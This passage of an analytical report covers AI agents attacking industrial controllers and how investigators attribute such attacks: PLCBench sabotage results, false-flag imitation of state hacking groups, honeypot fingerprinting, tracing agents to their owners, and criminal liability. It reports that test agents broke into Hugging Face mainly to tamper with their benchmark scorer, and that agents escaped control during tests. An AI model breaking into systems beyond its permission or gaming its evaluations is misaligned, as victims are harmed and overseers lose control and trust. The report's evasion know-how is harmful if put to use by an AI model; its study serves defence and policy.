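Forescout, another security company, reported in September 2026 on a test with a real controller. Its researchers had already developed an attack that let them run their own code on one controller and wanted Claude to adapt it to a related controller from the same manufacturer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 crashed the device but struggled to do more. After switching to Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers obtained a working attack. The work took about eight hours, and its final stage cost more than $500 in model use.

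Claude worked with expert researchers, who supplied the original attack, told it what to concentrate on and steered it away from false leads. Once the main problem was solved, Claude produced two working versions in 12 minutes. It then disabled the controller while trying to improve them. Forescout concluded that attackers would probably prefer easier methods for now because of the difficulty, cost and expertise involved.

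The accident would have been a setback for an attacker who wanted quiet, lasting control of a plant, since it would have lost them the device and might have alerted the operators. An attacker who only wanted to disable a controller would have succeeded, though in this test that still took a specialist's help.

### Holding a process in a dangerous state

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the physical side. The researchers connected four commercial controllers to computer simulations of four industrial processes, such as filling a tank or controlling a temperature. Each agent could already reach a controller over the network. It received a description of the process, readings from it and a harmful physical goal, but no instructions on how to communicate with the controller or reach the goal. It had up to 100 actions to bring the process to the specified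 state and hold it there for 30 seconds.

Five models each attempted every combination of controller and process three times, for a total of 240 runs. The researchers scored each run from independent records rather than the agents' own accounts.

| Stage | Runs that reached it |
|---|---|
| Found the controller's communication service | 191 |
| Read valid data from the controller | 142 |
| Changed some data | 141 |
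| Changed data that the process depended on | 137 |
| Kept the process in an abnormal state for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the full harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 |

Agents failed mainly at two points. In 98 runs, they never established working communication with the controller. In another 62, they changed something the process depended on but couldn't hold the harmful state, because the controller's ordinary corrections or protective logic counteracted the change, or because several parts of the process had to change together. Among runs that made a relevant change, 25 of 34 reached the goal on the simplest process, compared with 11 of 33 on the process with four connected tanks.

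The overall success rate was 31%, but it varied widely between models. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, and at least once in each of the 16 combinations. The next best, Gemini 3.5 Flash, succeeded in 15 runs. Once GPT 5.5 had made a relevant change, it reached the goal in 95% of runs (38 of 40), compared with 38% (37 of 97) for the other four models combined. In eight of its ten failed runs, GPT 5.5 never made a relevant change. This resembles the AISI result, in which reaching the control system was harder than operating its controls.

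Zhou and colleagues conclude that a capable agent can increasingly learn about a particular plant during an attack, whereas an attacker once had to collect that knowledge beforehand. Proctor's claim that the second half requires few resources also seems right for GPT 5.5 under these conditions, though not for the weaker models.

PLCBench made the agent's task easier in one important way, by telling it which physical state to create. An expert had already chosen that state, so the agent only had to work out how to bring it about. The intruder at the Israeli food plant also had to know, or find out, what would destroy a compressor. A beginner might be able to ask a model what would cause such damage, but this experiment didn't test that.

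More detailed readings from the process also helped the agents. In a matched set of 90 runs, the share that reached the goal after making a relevant change rose from 44% to 64% with these readings, while the agents' ability to communicate with the controller stayed the same. A real attacker might have worse information than these agents had, and would then find the physical part of the attack harder.

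The results do not measure uplift, because no people attempted the same tasks with or without AI, or the effect of delegating goals, because every agent received a goal. The researchers also wrote the harness, which included general advice on testing a change and checking how the industrial process responded.

### Safety systems and operators

PLCBench's test plants had some automatic protection, but it didn't rule out every harmful state. Better protection might have stopped more of the runs. Zhou and colleagues recommend independent safety mechanisms where an accident would be serious, so that an attacker who controls the main controller can't also switch off the protection.

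The experiment had no human operators. In a third of the runs where the agent kept a process abnormal for five seconds, it then failed to hold the full harmful state for 30 seconds, so an operator may have time to step in, though the researchers didn't measure how much. Attackers can also deceive operators. Help Net Security describes a suspected Iran-affiliated group that has attacked American industrial controllers since at least March 2026 and put false readings on operators' screens.

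Across these cases and tests, agents have taken over some parts of sabotage more fully than others.

| Part of the work | Real attacks | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing an industrial target | Claude did this at Monterrey | Not tested separately |
| Writing tools for controllers | AI did this in the August advisory | Claude adapted an attack with expert help |
| Getting from the office network to the controls | Claude failed at Monterrey | An agent succeeded in 3 of 10 runs on an undefended network |
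| Planning the steps to a stated objective | Not documented | Three models succeeded about 90% of the time |
| Holding a process in a specified harmful state | Not documented | Agents succeeded in 75 of 240 runs with simulated plants |
| Working out which state would wreck a particular plant | Not documented | Not tested |
| Overcoming independent safety systems and alert operators | Not documented | Not tested |

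For a beginner, the last two rows are the most important gaps, because nobody has shown that an agent can supply the engineering judgement or deal with a plant's staff. The rows above them may already be out of date, because Forescout used models older than the two Astra models that solved Zero Energy, as did Zhou and colleagues. These tests include no published result for either Astra model on a physical controller.

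## Whether investigators can identify who is behind an agent's attack

Five US agencies described the attackers' scripts and targets in their August advisory on industrial controllers but didn't name the attackers. Evidence of how an attack happened is usually easier to find than evidence of who ordered it. Delegating goals to an agent could make the person behind an attack even harder to identify, because the agent makes many of the choices that investigators would otherwise use to recognise them. But an agent can also leave records that a human attacker doesn't.

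### How investigators combine evidence

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe attribution as an effort to reduce uncertainty, which can partly succeed. They divide it into three layers: tactical (how the attackers got in and what their software did), operational (the overall design of the attack and the attackers' profile), and strategic (who was responsible and why). Investigators can often answer tactical questions from the affected machines, but strategic answers depend more on assumptions and judgement, so uncertainty tends to grow from one layer to the next.

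An investigation can also start at the strategic layer. A political crisis or a tip from an intelligence service may lead investigators to look for an attack before any technical alarm goes off. They then check their suspicions against technical evidence and revise them if the evidence doesn't fit.

The main kinds of evidence can each mislead in their own way.

| Evidence | What investigators might find | Why it can mislead |
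|---|---|---|
| TTPs | The attack follows a known group's habits | Other attackers share those habits or copy them |
| Infrastructure | A server also featured in an earlier attack | Attackers rent and hijack servers |
| Language | Notes in the code are in Korean | Anyone can plant notes in Korean |
| Timing | The activity fits office hours in one time zone | Attackers can schedule work for other hours |
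| Motive | The stolen files would interest one government | Several governments may want the same files |
| Intelligence | An intercepted message names the operator | Outsiders often can't check it |

Investigators can be more confident when several kinds of evidence agree, especially if one person would have had difficulty faking them all.

### How much a familiar pattern proves

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a familiar pattern of techniques should change an investigator's mind. If the only suspects are a state group and a lone actor, the rule is:

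odds on the state group after seeing the pattern = odds before × P(pattern if state group) / P(pattern if lone actor)

Suppose investigators start out thinking that a state group and a lone actor are equally likely to be behind an attack. They then find a pattern that appears in 60% of the state group's attacks and 5% of the lone actor's. This multiplies the odds that the state group was responsible by 12, raising the probability from 50% to about 92%. If an agent lets the lone actor produce the same pattern in 40% of attacks, finding it multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the probability rises only to 60%.

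These figures are invented, and real investigations rarely start from even odds. The starting odds can affect the conclusion more than the attack's pattern does. *Honing Cyber Attribution* recommends first narrowing the suspects to states with the capacity and incentive to act, then considering the characteristics of the attack.

| Chance of state group before seeing the pattern | After, if lone actors show it in 5% of attacks | After, if lone actors show it in 40% |
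|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 14% |
| 50% | 92% | 60% |
| 90% | 99% | 93% |

If agents make lone actors more capable, investigators can rule out fewer suspects for lack of capacity. Suppose agents triple the number of attacks by lone actors while the state group carries out as many as before. Odds that were even become 3 to 1 against the state group, and seeing the weakened pattern raises the probability that it was responsible from 25% to only 33%. Reducing the skill an attack requires would therefore also make attribution harder, because investigators need more evidence to single out one suspect when more people could have carried out the attack.

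Other evidence can make up for a weakened pattern. Suppose the attack also came from a server that the state group is ten times as likely as the lone actor to use. Together, the two pieces of evidence multiply the odds by 15, which turns even odds into a 94% chance that the state group was responsible. This assumes that the two are independent. If an agent that imitates the group's techniques would also choose a similar server, the server adds less evidence.

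The state group may also start using the same agent as everyone else and let it choose the methods. The pattern would then be equally common among both suspects, so it would no longer be evidence for either.

### One model with five state profiles

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026) argues that agents are already undermining attribution based on attackers' tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a capable hacking group that keeps up its attacks over long periods, often for a state. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 profiles of five such groups and had it attack two simulated networks, one modelled on a company and the other on a military exercise. Two AI models took turns as the defender, for a total of 20 experiments.

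The attacking agent succeeded in all ten experiments on the company network. On the military network, which had stronger barriers between its parts, all ten ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. The researchers then compared the agent's techniques on the company network with those listed for each group in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. Precision is the share of the agent's techniques that appear in the group's documented profile.

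| Group imitated | State linked to the group | Techniques the agent used | Techniques also in the group's profile | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | Russia | 41 | 33 | 80% |
| APT28 | Russia | 45 | 32 | 71% |
| APT41 | China | 42 | 27 | 64% |
| APT44 (Sandworm) | Russia | 42 | 25 | 60% |
| Lazarus Group | North Korea | 38 | 21 | 55% |

Balassone and colleagues conclude that investigators could plausibly mistake these attacks for the real groups' work, so anyone with access to a suitable model could run a false-flag operation, an attack designed to incriminate somebody else. Such operations predate AI agents. According to the profile of Sandworm, the group planted North Korean and Chinese code in its attack on the 2018 Olympics. If the conclusion is right, agents would let people without Sandworm's resources carry out similar deceptions.

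The precision figures don't establish this, mainly because the researchers wrote the profiles from the same MITRE pages they used for scoring. The instructions included each group's characteristic techniques, some with example commands. A high score therefore partly measures how well the model followed instructions.

The figures also lack a baseline, because the experiment had no agent without a profile and the researchers didn't report how well each agent matched the other four groups. If the agent imitating APT28 had also matched 68% of its techniques to the Lazarus profile, its 71% match with APT28 would be little evidence that it had imitated that group in particular. About a dozen techniques, such as running Windows commands and looking for passwords in files, appear in the paper's lists for all five groups, and the agent used them under every profile. These shared techniques could account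 for between a third and just over half of the matches.

Precision can be high even if most of a group's behaviour is missing. The agent used 4% to 34% of the documented techniques that were possible on these networks, depending on the experiment. The researchers found no custom malware and no attempt to destroy forensic evidence under any profile. Custom malware can be more distinctive than a list of common techniques, so an analyst might have noticed its absence.

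Balassone and colleagues didn't try to attribute the attacks, either by asking analysts which group was responsible or by training a classifier to guess. A precision of 71% therefore doesn't mean that an investigator would have a 71% chance of blaming APT28. A direct test would give analysts the records without the labels, mixed with records of attacks by people and by agents that had no profile. With five groups to choose from, random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

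The attacking model also drafted the list of techniques from the records, although a person checked it. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops the agent framework used in the experiments, but the paper declares no competing interests.

### Similar behaviour under every profile

The experiment is better evidence of a different problem, that attacks by agents may all look alike. According to Balassone and colleagues, the agent began every experiment by scanning the network, identifying services and guessing passwords, whichever group it was imitating. In eight of the ten attacks on the company network, it took over the same defensive tool and used it to control other machines, though none of the profiles had suggested this. The attacks differed by profile mostly in the later stages.

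The paper's abstract emphasises imitation, but according to its discussion, the agents' traces bore little resemblance to the assigned profiles and were "too generic" to tell the groups apart. A generic attack gives investigators no reason to blame any particular group, whereas a convincing false flag would lead them to blame the wrong one.

Some of the similarity may have come from the test itself. Every attack on the company network faced the same layout and weaknesses, including a defensive tool that still had its original password. Human teams might have exploited it too. The experiment had no human attackers for comparison, and it used one attacking model and mostly one harness. In a preliminary check with a different harness, agents reproduced recognisable behaviour for two of the five profiles.

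The two findings also involve different amounts of delegation. The operator gave the agent the same goal under every profile and let it work alone, but each profile added thousands of tokens of instructions on how to behave. Imitating a group therefore took a detailed description of its methods, even if an impostor could copy most of that description from a public catalogue. Someone who states only a goal would be more likely to get generic behaviour.

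### Sophistication, motive and leftover access

Anthropic reports that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it. Investigators could once treat custom tools and dozens of simultaneous victims as evidence of a state or a large criminal group. Anthropic has since seen a lone hacktivist, a criminal group and a suspected Russian espionage operation work in similar ways, and it now considers intent the main difference between them.

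If a person names the target, that choice is still evidence of motive when an agent carries out the attack. An attacker who repeatedly steals information about Ukrainian drones probably works for somebody who wants it. But intent is harder to establish than technique. Rid and Buchanan place it in their strategic layer, where several explanations may fit the same facts.

When an attacker gives an agent a vague goal, the agent's actions can mislead investigators about the attacker's motive. At the Monterrey water utility, the attacker had asked Claude only for intelligence from across the network. Investigators who saw only Claude's attempts to log in to a server connected to the control systems might have concluded that the attacker meant to sabotage the water supply.

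An agent can also make it harder to tell two attacks apart. In RAND's retest of security challenges, one AI model used progress that a different model had already made on the same target. Sperisen and colleagues warn that this could complicate attribution if victims leave earlier intrusions partly unresolved. Suppose a state group breaks into a company and leaves a way back in, and a criminal's agent finds it a month later and steals the customer database. Investigators who recognise the state group's tools may blame that group for the theft as well. People have always been able to use another intruder's access, but someone who delegated the whole job to an agent may not know that the agent did so.

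### Recognising the model and harness

Attackers who use agents may be harder to tell apart, but the agents may have recognisable habits of their own. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tested whether a defender could identify the model and harness behind an attack.

The researchers used honeypots, which are decoy systems built to attract attackers. An agent had to supply information before it could get anything from the decoy. Some requests encouraged the agent to name its model, while others made it write text that the researchers could compare with samples from known models, since models differ in wording and organisation. To recognise harnesses, the researchers looked for small differences in how each one handled information and carried out actions.

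| Method | Accuracy in identifying the model among 15 |
|---|---|
| The agent's own statements | 84–90% |
| Writing style alone | 36–54% |
| Both together | 90–92% |

Style alone did better than random guessing, which would be right about 7% of the time, though it would often have led to the wrong model. Most of the accuracy came from agents naming themselves, but they gave at least one false name in 32% of attacks, usually that of an older model. A simple rule for ignoring common false names recovered the right answer in most cases. Accuracy changed little when the researchers tested the method on a harness or kind of task left out of the training data.

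In a separate experiment, the method identified the harness among four candidates in 92% of attacks. It may have identified Claude Code partly from the model's behaviour, because the researchers ran Claude Code only with Claude Opus 5 and ran no other harness with that model.

An attacker who knows about the method can tell an agent to lie about which model it is. When the researchers tried this with six models, accuracy fell to 8%, because the method still relied on the agents' statements. Accuracy rose to 79% after they changed the method to accept a name only if they had writing samples from that model, and otherwise to rely on style. But they tested only three false names and one kind of task, and they already had samples of all six models performing it. Real attackers could be more varied, and the method can identify only agents that visit a decoy.

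Other evidence suggests that agents leave recognisable traces. Pasquini and colleagues cite a study, *Trace*, which identified the correct model family out of seven in 98% of sessions, although it used only one scenario and one model from each family. They also cite a real case in which the security company Palo Alto Networks identified an attacker's model and harness from records the attacker had accidentally left exposed.

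### From the software to a suspect

Identifying the AI model used in an attack narrows the suspects only if some of them use that model more than others. Suppose one group uses a particular model in 30% of its attacks, and everybody else uses it in 2% of theirs. Knowing with certainty that an attack used that model would multiply the odds that the group was responsible by 15. If the identification method were 90% accurate and spread its errors evenly over 14 other models, the factor would be about 11. If everybody used the model in 30% of attacks, identifying it would not change the odds.

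An unusual combination of model and harness could help investigators link several attacks, even if they don't know who was responsible for any of them. But the attacker can change models, and other attackers can adopt the same combination. The most popular agents are the least useful for identifying a suspect because they are likely to appear in many attacks.

Investigators also can't identify an account from the software alone, because thousands of customers may use the same model from the same company. Only the company's records can show which customer was running the agent at a given time.

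### Tracing an agent to its owner

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to connect what a victim sees an agent do with the account behind the agent, which the AI company can see.

An authorised investigator would place distinctive material where the agent is likely to read it. The agent would send that material to its model, and the AI company would search its records for it within a short period. The company would then give the investigator a ranked list of matching sessions to review, without revealing its other customers' conversations.

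If the operator does not try to evade tracing, the marker can be a unique string of characters. The researchers recovered every such string that reached the model. Ordinary software can remove a string before it reaches the model, for example by summarising a web page, so they also tested markers that combine features of the material's meaning and structure. These are harder to remove, but they can also appear in innocent sessions.

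| Setting | Marked sessions found, no evasion | Marked sessions found, targeted evasion | Unmarked sessions that also matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on websites | 96.4% | 71.4% | 3.6% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 19.2% | 1.5% |

In related tests with different settings, targeted evasion cut the share of hacking challenges the agent solved from 39% to 17%, and from 31% to 9%, because the agent also lost information it needed. These tests used 15 challenges and a fairly small model, so a stronger agent might cope better.

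A false-match rate of 3.6% would also produce many false matches in a large search. If 10,000 unrelated sessions were active at the time, about 360 would match by chance, alongside perhaps one that belonged to the attacker. Each match would then have less than a 0.3% chance of being the right one. Ranking the matches or repeating the test with new markers would help. If errors were independent, three rounds would leave fewer than one false match on average and still find the attacker's session about 90% of the time, if the attacker did not try to evade detection. In practice, a session that matches once by chance may be more likely to match again, and repeating the test would require the agent to keep reading the investigator's material.

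Identifying the model used in an attack could make the attacker easier to trace, because investigators would have a better idea which company to ask. This works best when only one company offers the model. Many companies host the same open-weight models, so identifying one of those may leave a long list of companies to contact.

In July 2026, agents from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected the attack and began reconstructing it, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its own systems. According to Chocron and colleagues, investigators established the source only when the two inquiries connected. Hugging Face had no standard way to tell from the traffic it received which AI company to contact, which shows why a direct route to that company might be useful.

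The researchers accept that existing methods can solve individual cases. But they worry that each case needs its own investigation across several organisations, while agents can attack many victims at once. Suppose investigators have time for 100 cases a year. If the number of attacks rises from 200 to 2,000, the share they can investigate falls from 50% to 5%, even if no attack is any harder to trace. Rid and Buchanan note that the damage often determines how much effort goes into an investigation, so many small attacks might receive very little.

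### What AI companies' records have revealed

AI companies can already attribute some attacks using their own records, without any markers. Anthropic's September report gives several examples, some of which come closer than others to naming a person or a sponsor.

| Operation | Evidence Anthropic describes | How far the attribution went |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, espionage | An operator's alias and language, the group's methods and targets | Consistent with public reports about Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state group |
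| GTG-10007, espionage | Language, likely city, studies and job applications | Two operators identified as students, with no sponsor named |
| ShinyHunters affiliates, extortion | Aliases, language, and shared approaches and aims | Suspected members of a known criminal collective |
| A network of about 70 fake news sites | Registration and hosting records, and a single Claude account | A French advertising agency, but not the customers who paid it |

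Delegation to agents didn't prevent these attributions. In the Russian operation, the agents repeatedly changed the malware, which made its code a less stable clue, but the operator's alias, the language and the interest in Ukrainian drones still connected the activity to a likely sponsor. For the news sites, Anthropic could trace the operator but couldn't confirm who had commissioned the articles, and it found no evidence that a government had directed them.

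Outside evidence sometimes confirms a company's attribution, which is valuable because most outsiders can't check an attribution that relies on private conversations. Anthropic investigated a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from a group of investigators who track the Wagner mercenary organisation. The investigators' reporting independently confirmed the identities of the people involved.

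These are selected cases, so they don't reveal how often the method works.

### Stolen accounts and private models

Stolen credentials make an account less reliable evidence of who the attacker is. AI companies give customers API keys, codes that let software use a model at the customer's expense. Anthropic points out that a thief can sell a stolen key or use the model for free, and that the key also hides the thief because the activity appears to come from the key's owner.

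The hacktivist who targeted European political organisations used only stolen keys for a month, mixing the attacks with the owners' legitimate traffic. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks, partly to attack other organisations. In such a case, the tracing method of Chocron and colleagues could work perfectly and still lead investigators to another victim. Fraudulent resellers create a similar problem because the AI company may see the reseller's account but have no direct record of the customer.

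A stolen key can hide who is using the model, but the conversations can still contain clues about that person. Anthropic learned that the hacktivist spoke French, which organisations the person had attacked and what happened to the stolen data, but its report doesn't name the person.

Chocron and colleagues exclude attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers, because no AI company has a record of the conversation. Investigators could still identify the model using Pasquini and colleagues' decoys, which rely only on the agent's behaviour, but they would have no company to ask which account was used.

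The records may then exist on the attacker's own machine. Attackers can expose them by mistake, as happened in the case that Palo Alto Networks solved, and police could also seize the machine. A detailed log of the agent's actions and its operator's requests may give investigators stronger evidence than they would get from an attacker who typed every command.

Investigators can trace an attack to a person through a model provider only if several conditions hold. Suppose 70% of attackers use a model hosted by a company that cooperates, the search finds the right session 71% of the time despite evasion, and 60% of the accounts it finds are registered to the attacker under a traceable name. Investigators would then identify the attacker in about 30% of cases. The 71% comes from an experiment, but the 70% and 60% are invented. A beginner with a personal account would be much easier to find than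 this average suggests, while a state group with its own computers might never appear in a company's records. Tracing through providers would therefore probably work best against beginners, who gain the most skill from agents.

### What delegation hides beyond a shared tool

Balassone and colleagues note that common hacking toolkits complicated attribution before attackers had agents. Investigators could still look at how attackers used a toolkit, including the order of their steps, their mistakes and the hours they worked. When an attacker delegates a goal, the agent makes many of those choices.

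| Evidence | Shared toolkit, person gives each command | Shared agent, person gives a goal |
|---|---|---|
| The tools | Common to many attackers | Common to many attackers, or newly written for each attack |
| Choice and order of steps | Mostly the person's | Mostly the agent's |
| Mistakes in commands | The person's | Mostly the agent's |
| Working hours | Usually the person's | Less informative, because the agent can work alone |
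| Servers and web addresses | The person's choice | The person's choice, unless the agent sets them up |
| Target and use of the results | The person's choice | The person's choice if the goal specifies them, otherwise partly the agent's |
| AI company's records | None | Account and requests, if a company hosts the model |

Most of the evidence that goal delegation itself removes is in the second and third rows of the table. The evidence in the first row is uninformative when attackers share a toolkit, even if they don't use AI. Stolen accounts and rented servers hide people whether or not they delegate goals to an agent, so these are not effects of delegation.

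The Russian operators delegated some of their infrastructure work to AI workflows, which registered web addresses and configured the servers for phishing emails. If many groups left such choices to the same agent, investigators could lose part of the evidence they now get from infrastructure. But a group that reused its own instructions might create a new pattern for investigators to recognise.

An experiment could measure how much delegation makes attackers harder to identify, separately from the effect of sharing a tool. Suppose 20 experienced hackers each attacked several similar networks in three ways: with their own tools, by giving exact commands to a shared agent, and by giving the same agent only a goal. Analysts would study some of each person's attacks, then try to match the rest to the hackers behind them. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

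If analysts correctly identified the attacker 60% of the time when hackers used personal tools, 40% when they gave commands to a shared agent, and 10% when they gave it goals, then sharing the agent would account for 20 percentage points of the lost accuracy and delegating goals for 30. The experiment by Balassone and colleagues can't provide these figures because it varied the profile but held the operator's goal constant. The proposed experiment would also need a comparison in which analysts could read the hackers' requests. People who leave identical traces on a victim's network may still word their goals differently, so an AI company's investigators might be able to tell them apart when the victim's investigators can't.

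## Legal responsibility for acts the person did not specify

Once investigators have found the person who ran an agent, a court still has to decide what that person is responsible for. Most serious crimes require proof of what the defendant wanted, knew or ignored. The commands a person typed are good evidence of this, but a person who gave an agent only a goal may never have mentioned the criminal act.

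### Four degrees of fault

Suppose a sales manager tells an agent, "Find out what our main competitor will charge next year." The manager says nothing about breaking in, but the agent gets into the competitor's private database without permission and returns the full price list.

The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template that many American states have drawn on, distinguishes four degrees of fault. English law uses similar ideas but defines them somewhat differently.

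| Degree of fault | Meaning | Facts that would fit the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | She wants it to happen | She hoped the agent would break in, and kept the request vague so that she could deny it |
| Knowledge | She is practically certain it will happen | She would have preferred a lawful method, but knew the prices existed only in the private database |
| Recklessness | She is aware of a serious, unjustified risk and takes it anyway | The agent broke into a supplier's system last month, and she used it again without restricting it |
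| Negligence | She is unaware of the risk, but a reasonable person would have noticed it | The agent's manual warned about break-ins, and she hadn't read it |

The instruction is the same ten words in every row, so prosecutors would need other evidence of her purpose, such as her earlier conversations or her reaction to the price list. Vague wording makes purpose harder to prove, and it also seems to have made cheating easier in the die-roll experiments. Deliberate ignorance is a weaker defence. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court treated people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it.

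### What the hacking laws require

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information. The law covers a manager who wanted a break-in, and probably one who knew it would happen.

The law may not cover a manager who was only reckless. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that a company could fall under a provision on recklessly causing damage if it disabled a capable model's safeguards and ran it with a connection to outside networks. But that provision applies recklessness only to the damage, and the access must still be intentional. A manager who merely risked a break-in could argue that she never intended any access.

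The two precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite don't remove this difficulty. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program had spread through university, government and military computers. Prosecutors had to prove that he intended the access, but not the damage. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court found that a car owner had adequately alleged intent after the manufacturer's remote update caused unintended damage. In both cases people deliberately sent out software to run on other people's machines, whereas the manager only asked a question about prices. According to Cohen and colleagues, no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion.

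Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, directs the US Attorney General to prioritise these cases. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the order mentions "employing AI agents" to access data unlawfully. The order affects which cases prosecutors pursue, but it can't change the intent that the statute requires.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar limit, since its basic offence requires a person to intend to secure access and to know that the access is unauthorised. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) therefore identifies a possible gap for people who negligently or recklessly release a dangerous system. Under the Act, however, the intent need not be directed at any particular computer or data, so someone who tells an agent to break into whatever it can find has the necessary intent even if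 the agent chooses every victim. Someone who leaves open whether the agent should break the law at all might have a defence.

### Accomplices, innocent agents and products

If the manager had hired a human hacker, prosecutors could have charged her as an accessory. Krook (2026) explains in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that under UK law, someone who intentionally encourages or assists a crime can be convicted as if they had committed it. But a person can be an accessory only if somebody else commits the crime, and an AI agent can't commit one because the law doesn't regard it as a person or as having a guilty mind.

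The doctrine of innocent agency covers people who act through someone blameless. A smuggler who tricks a courier into carrying drugs is guilty as the main offender, because the courier doesn't know what is in the bag. An AI agent resembles the courier, but the doctrine developed for human intermediaries, and Krook applies it to people whom an AI hires rather than to the AI itself. A court may not need the doctrine, since it could treat the agent as a tool, like the program in *Morris*. Under either approach, the manager must have the state of mind that the offence requires, so a court could convict her if she wanted the break-in, but not if she was merely careless.

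Just Security explains that to prove conspiracy, prosecutors must show that a defendant knowingly joined an agreement to commit an unlawful act and specifically intended that crime. An agreement requires at least two people, so a manager and her software can't form a conspiracy by themselves.

Criminals who replace human partners with AI agents could be harder to convict of crimes they didn't specify. Under a US federal rule from *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), conspirators can be guilty of further crimes that their partners commit to advance the plan, if those crimes were reasonably foreseeable. Suppose a manager and a hacker agree to break into a competitor's system to steal its price list, and the hacker also breaks into the system of the competitor's accountants to get it. The manager may be guilty of both break-ins. If an AI agent breaks into the accountants' system on its own initiative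 instead, prosecutors have no partner's crime to attribute to the manager, so they have to prove her own intent.

A product liability claim is a civil case, usually against the developer. In American law the victim may not have to prove that the developer was careless, only that the design was defective. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes using the record of the conversation to divide responsibility between user and developer. In one of its examples, a chatbot drifts into producing self-harm content, and nothing in the record connects that content to what the user wanted. The user's liability "detaches completely", and the developer is strictly liable for failing to build in a check of the chatbot's output against the user's goals. The manager's case is different because the break-in got her what she had asked for, so on this reasoning she probably couldn't shift all the responsibility to the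 developer.

The competitor would also have trouble recovering its loss under product liability law. American product liability law mainly covers injuries and property damage, while a stolen price list causes commercial loss. A 2024 European Union directive expressly treats software as a product but allows only natural persons to claim compensation. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes twelve cases that may show how American courts apply product liability to AI, but they concern psychological harm from ChatGPT, not intrusions.

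### The Hugging Face break-in

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were part of an OpenAI test of experimental models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit real software vulnerabilities. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the attack lasted roughly two and a half days and involved about 700 agents. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

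The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a human who knowingly broke in like this would have committed a crime. But no person seems to have wanted the attack. OpenAI had told the models to hack, as the broadcaster KQED puts it, but not to break into another company's servers.

Researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or credentials and shared infrastructure. The agents therefore broke in mainly to get better scores, and rarely seemed motivated to deceive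 people.

This investigation provides good evidence about the agents' motives, but because it didn't examine OpenAI's safeguards, it can't show whether OpenAI was careless, which would matter more in court.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. By the Model Penal Code's definitions, ignoring a warning one has understood may be reckless, while missing it is at most negligent.

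The state doesn't have to prove which of these happened, because it sued under its law on unfair business practices and for public nuisance, and neither claim depends on OpenAI having wanted the attack. The complaint also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards. According to Xinhua's account of the filing, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents.

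OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He also said that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

California is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. The penalties could reach $400,000 if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, or $5 billion if it counted a million misled users instead.

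### How large the gap in responsibility is

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. In Krook's summary of the argument, manufacturers can't foresee what a learning machine will do, so it is hard to hold them responsible. Society must then either ban such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they cause. Krook extends this argument to AI agents, whose behaviour users can't predict either.

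Negligence doesn't require anyone to foresee the exact act, which weakens the argument. The owner of an aggressive dog can be liable for letting it loose even without knowing whom it will bite. OpenAI may not have foreseen an attack on Hugging Face in particular, but California says it should have expected its agents to attack somebody. Mishcon de Reya points out that each incident also makes the next easier to foresee. Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that its models had got into three organisations' systems during tests.

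But recklessness or negligence is enough only where a law makes people liable for it. Recklessly causing a death can be manslaughter in much of the United States, whereas recklessly letting an agent steal a database may not be a hacking offence. The gap is therefore mainly in criminal law and concerns careless users and companies. It offers little protection to people like the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, who told an agent to take other companies' data.

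Civil claims can cover some of the careless cases, though the victim must prove a duty and a loss that the law recognises. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that responsibility may be divided among the model's developer, the company that deployed the agent, the platform and the other party to a transaction, each of whom can blame the others.

Another danger is punishing whoever was nearest to the harm. *Operational Agency* (2026) gives the example of a fatal 2018 accident with an Uber self-driving test car. Prosecutors charged the human safety driver but found no basis for criminal charges against the company.

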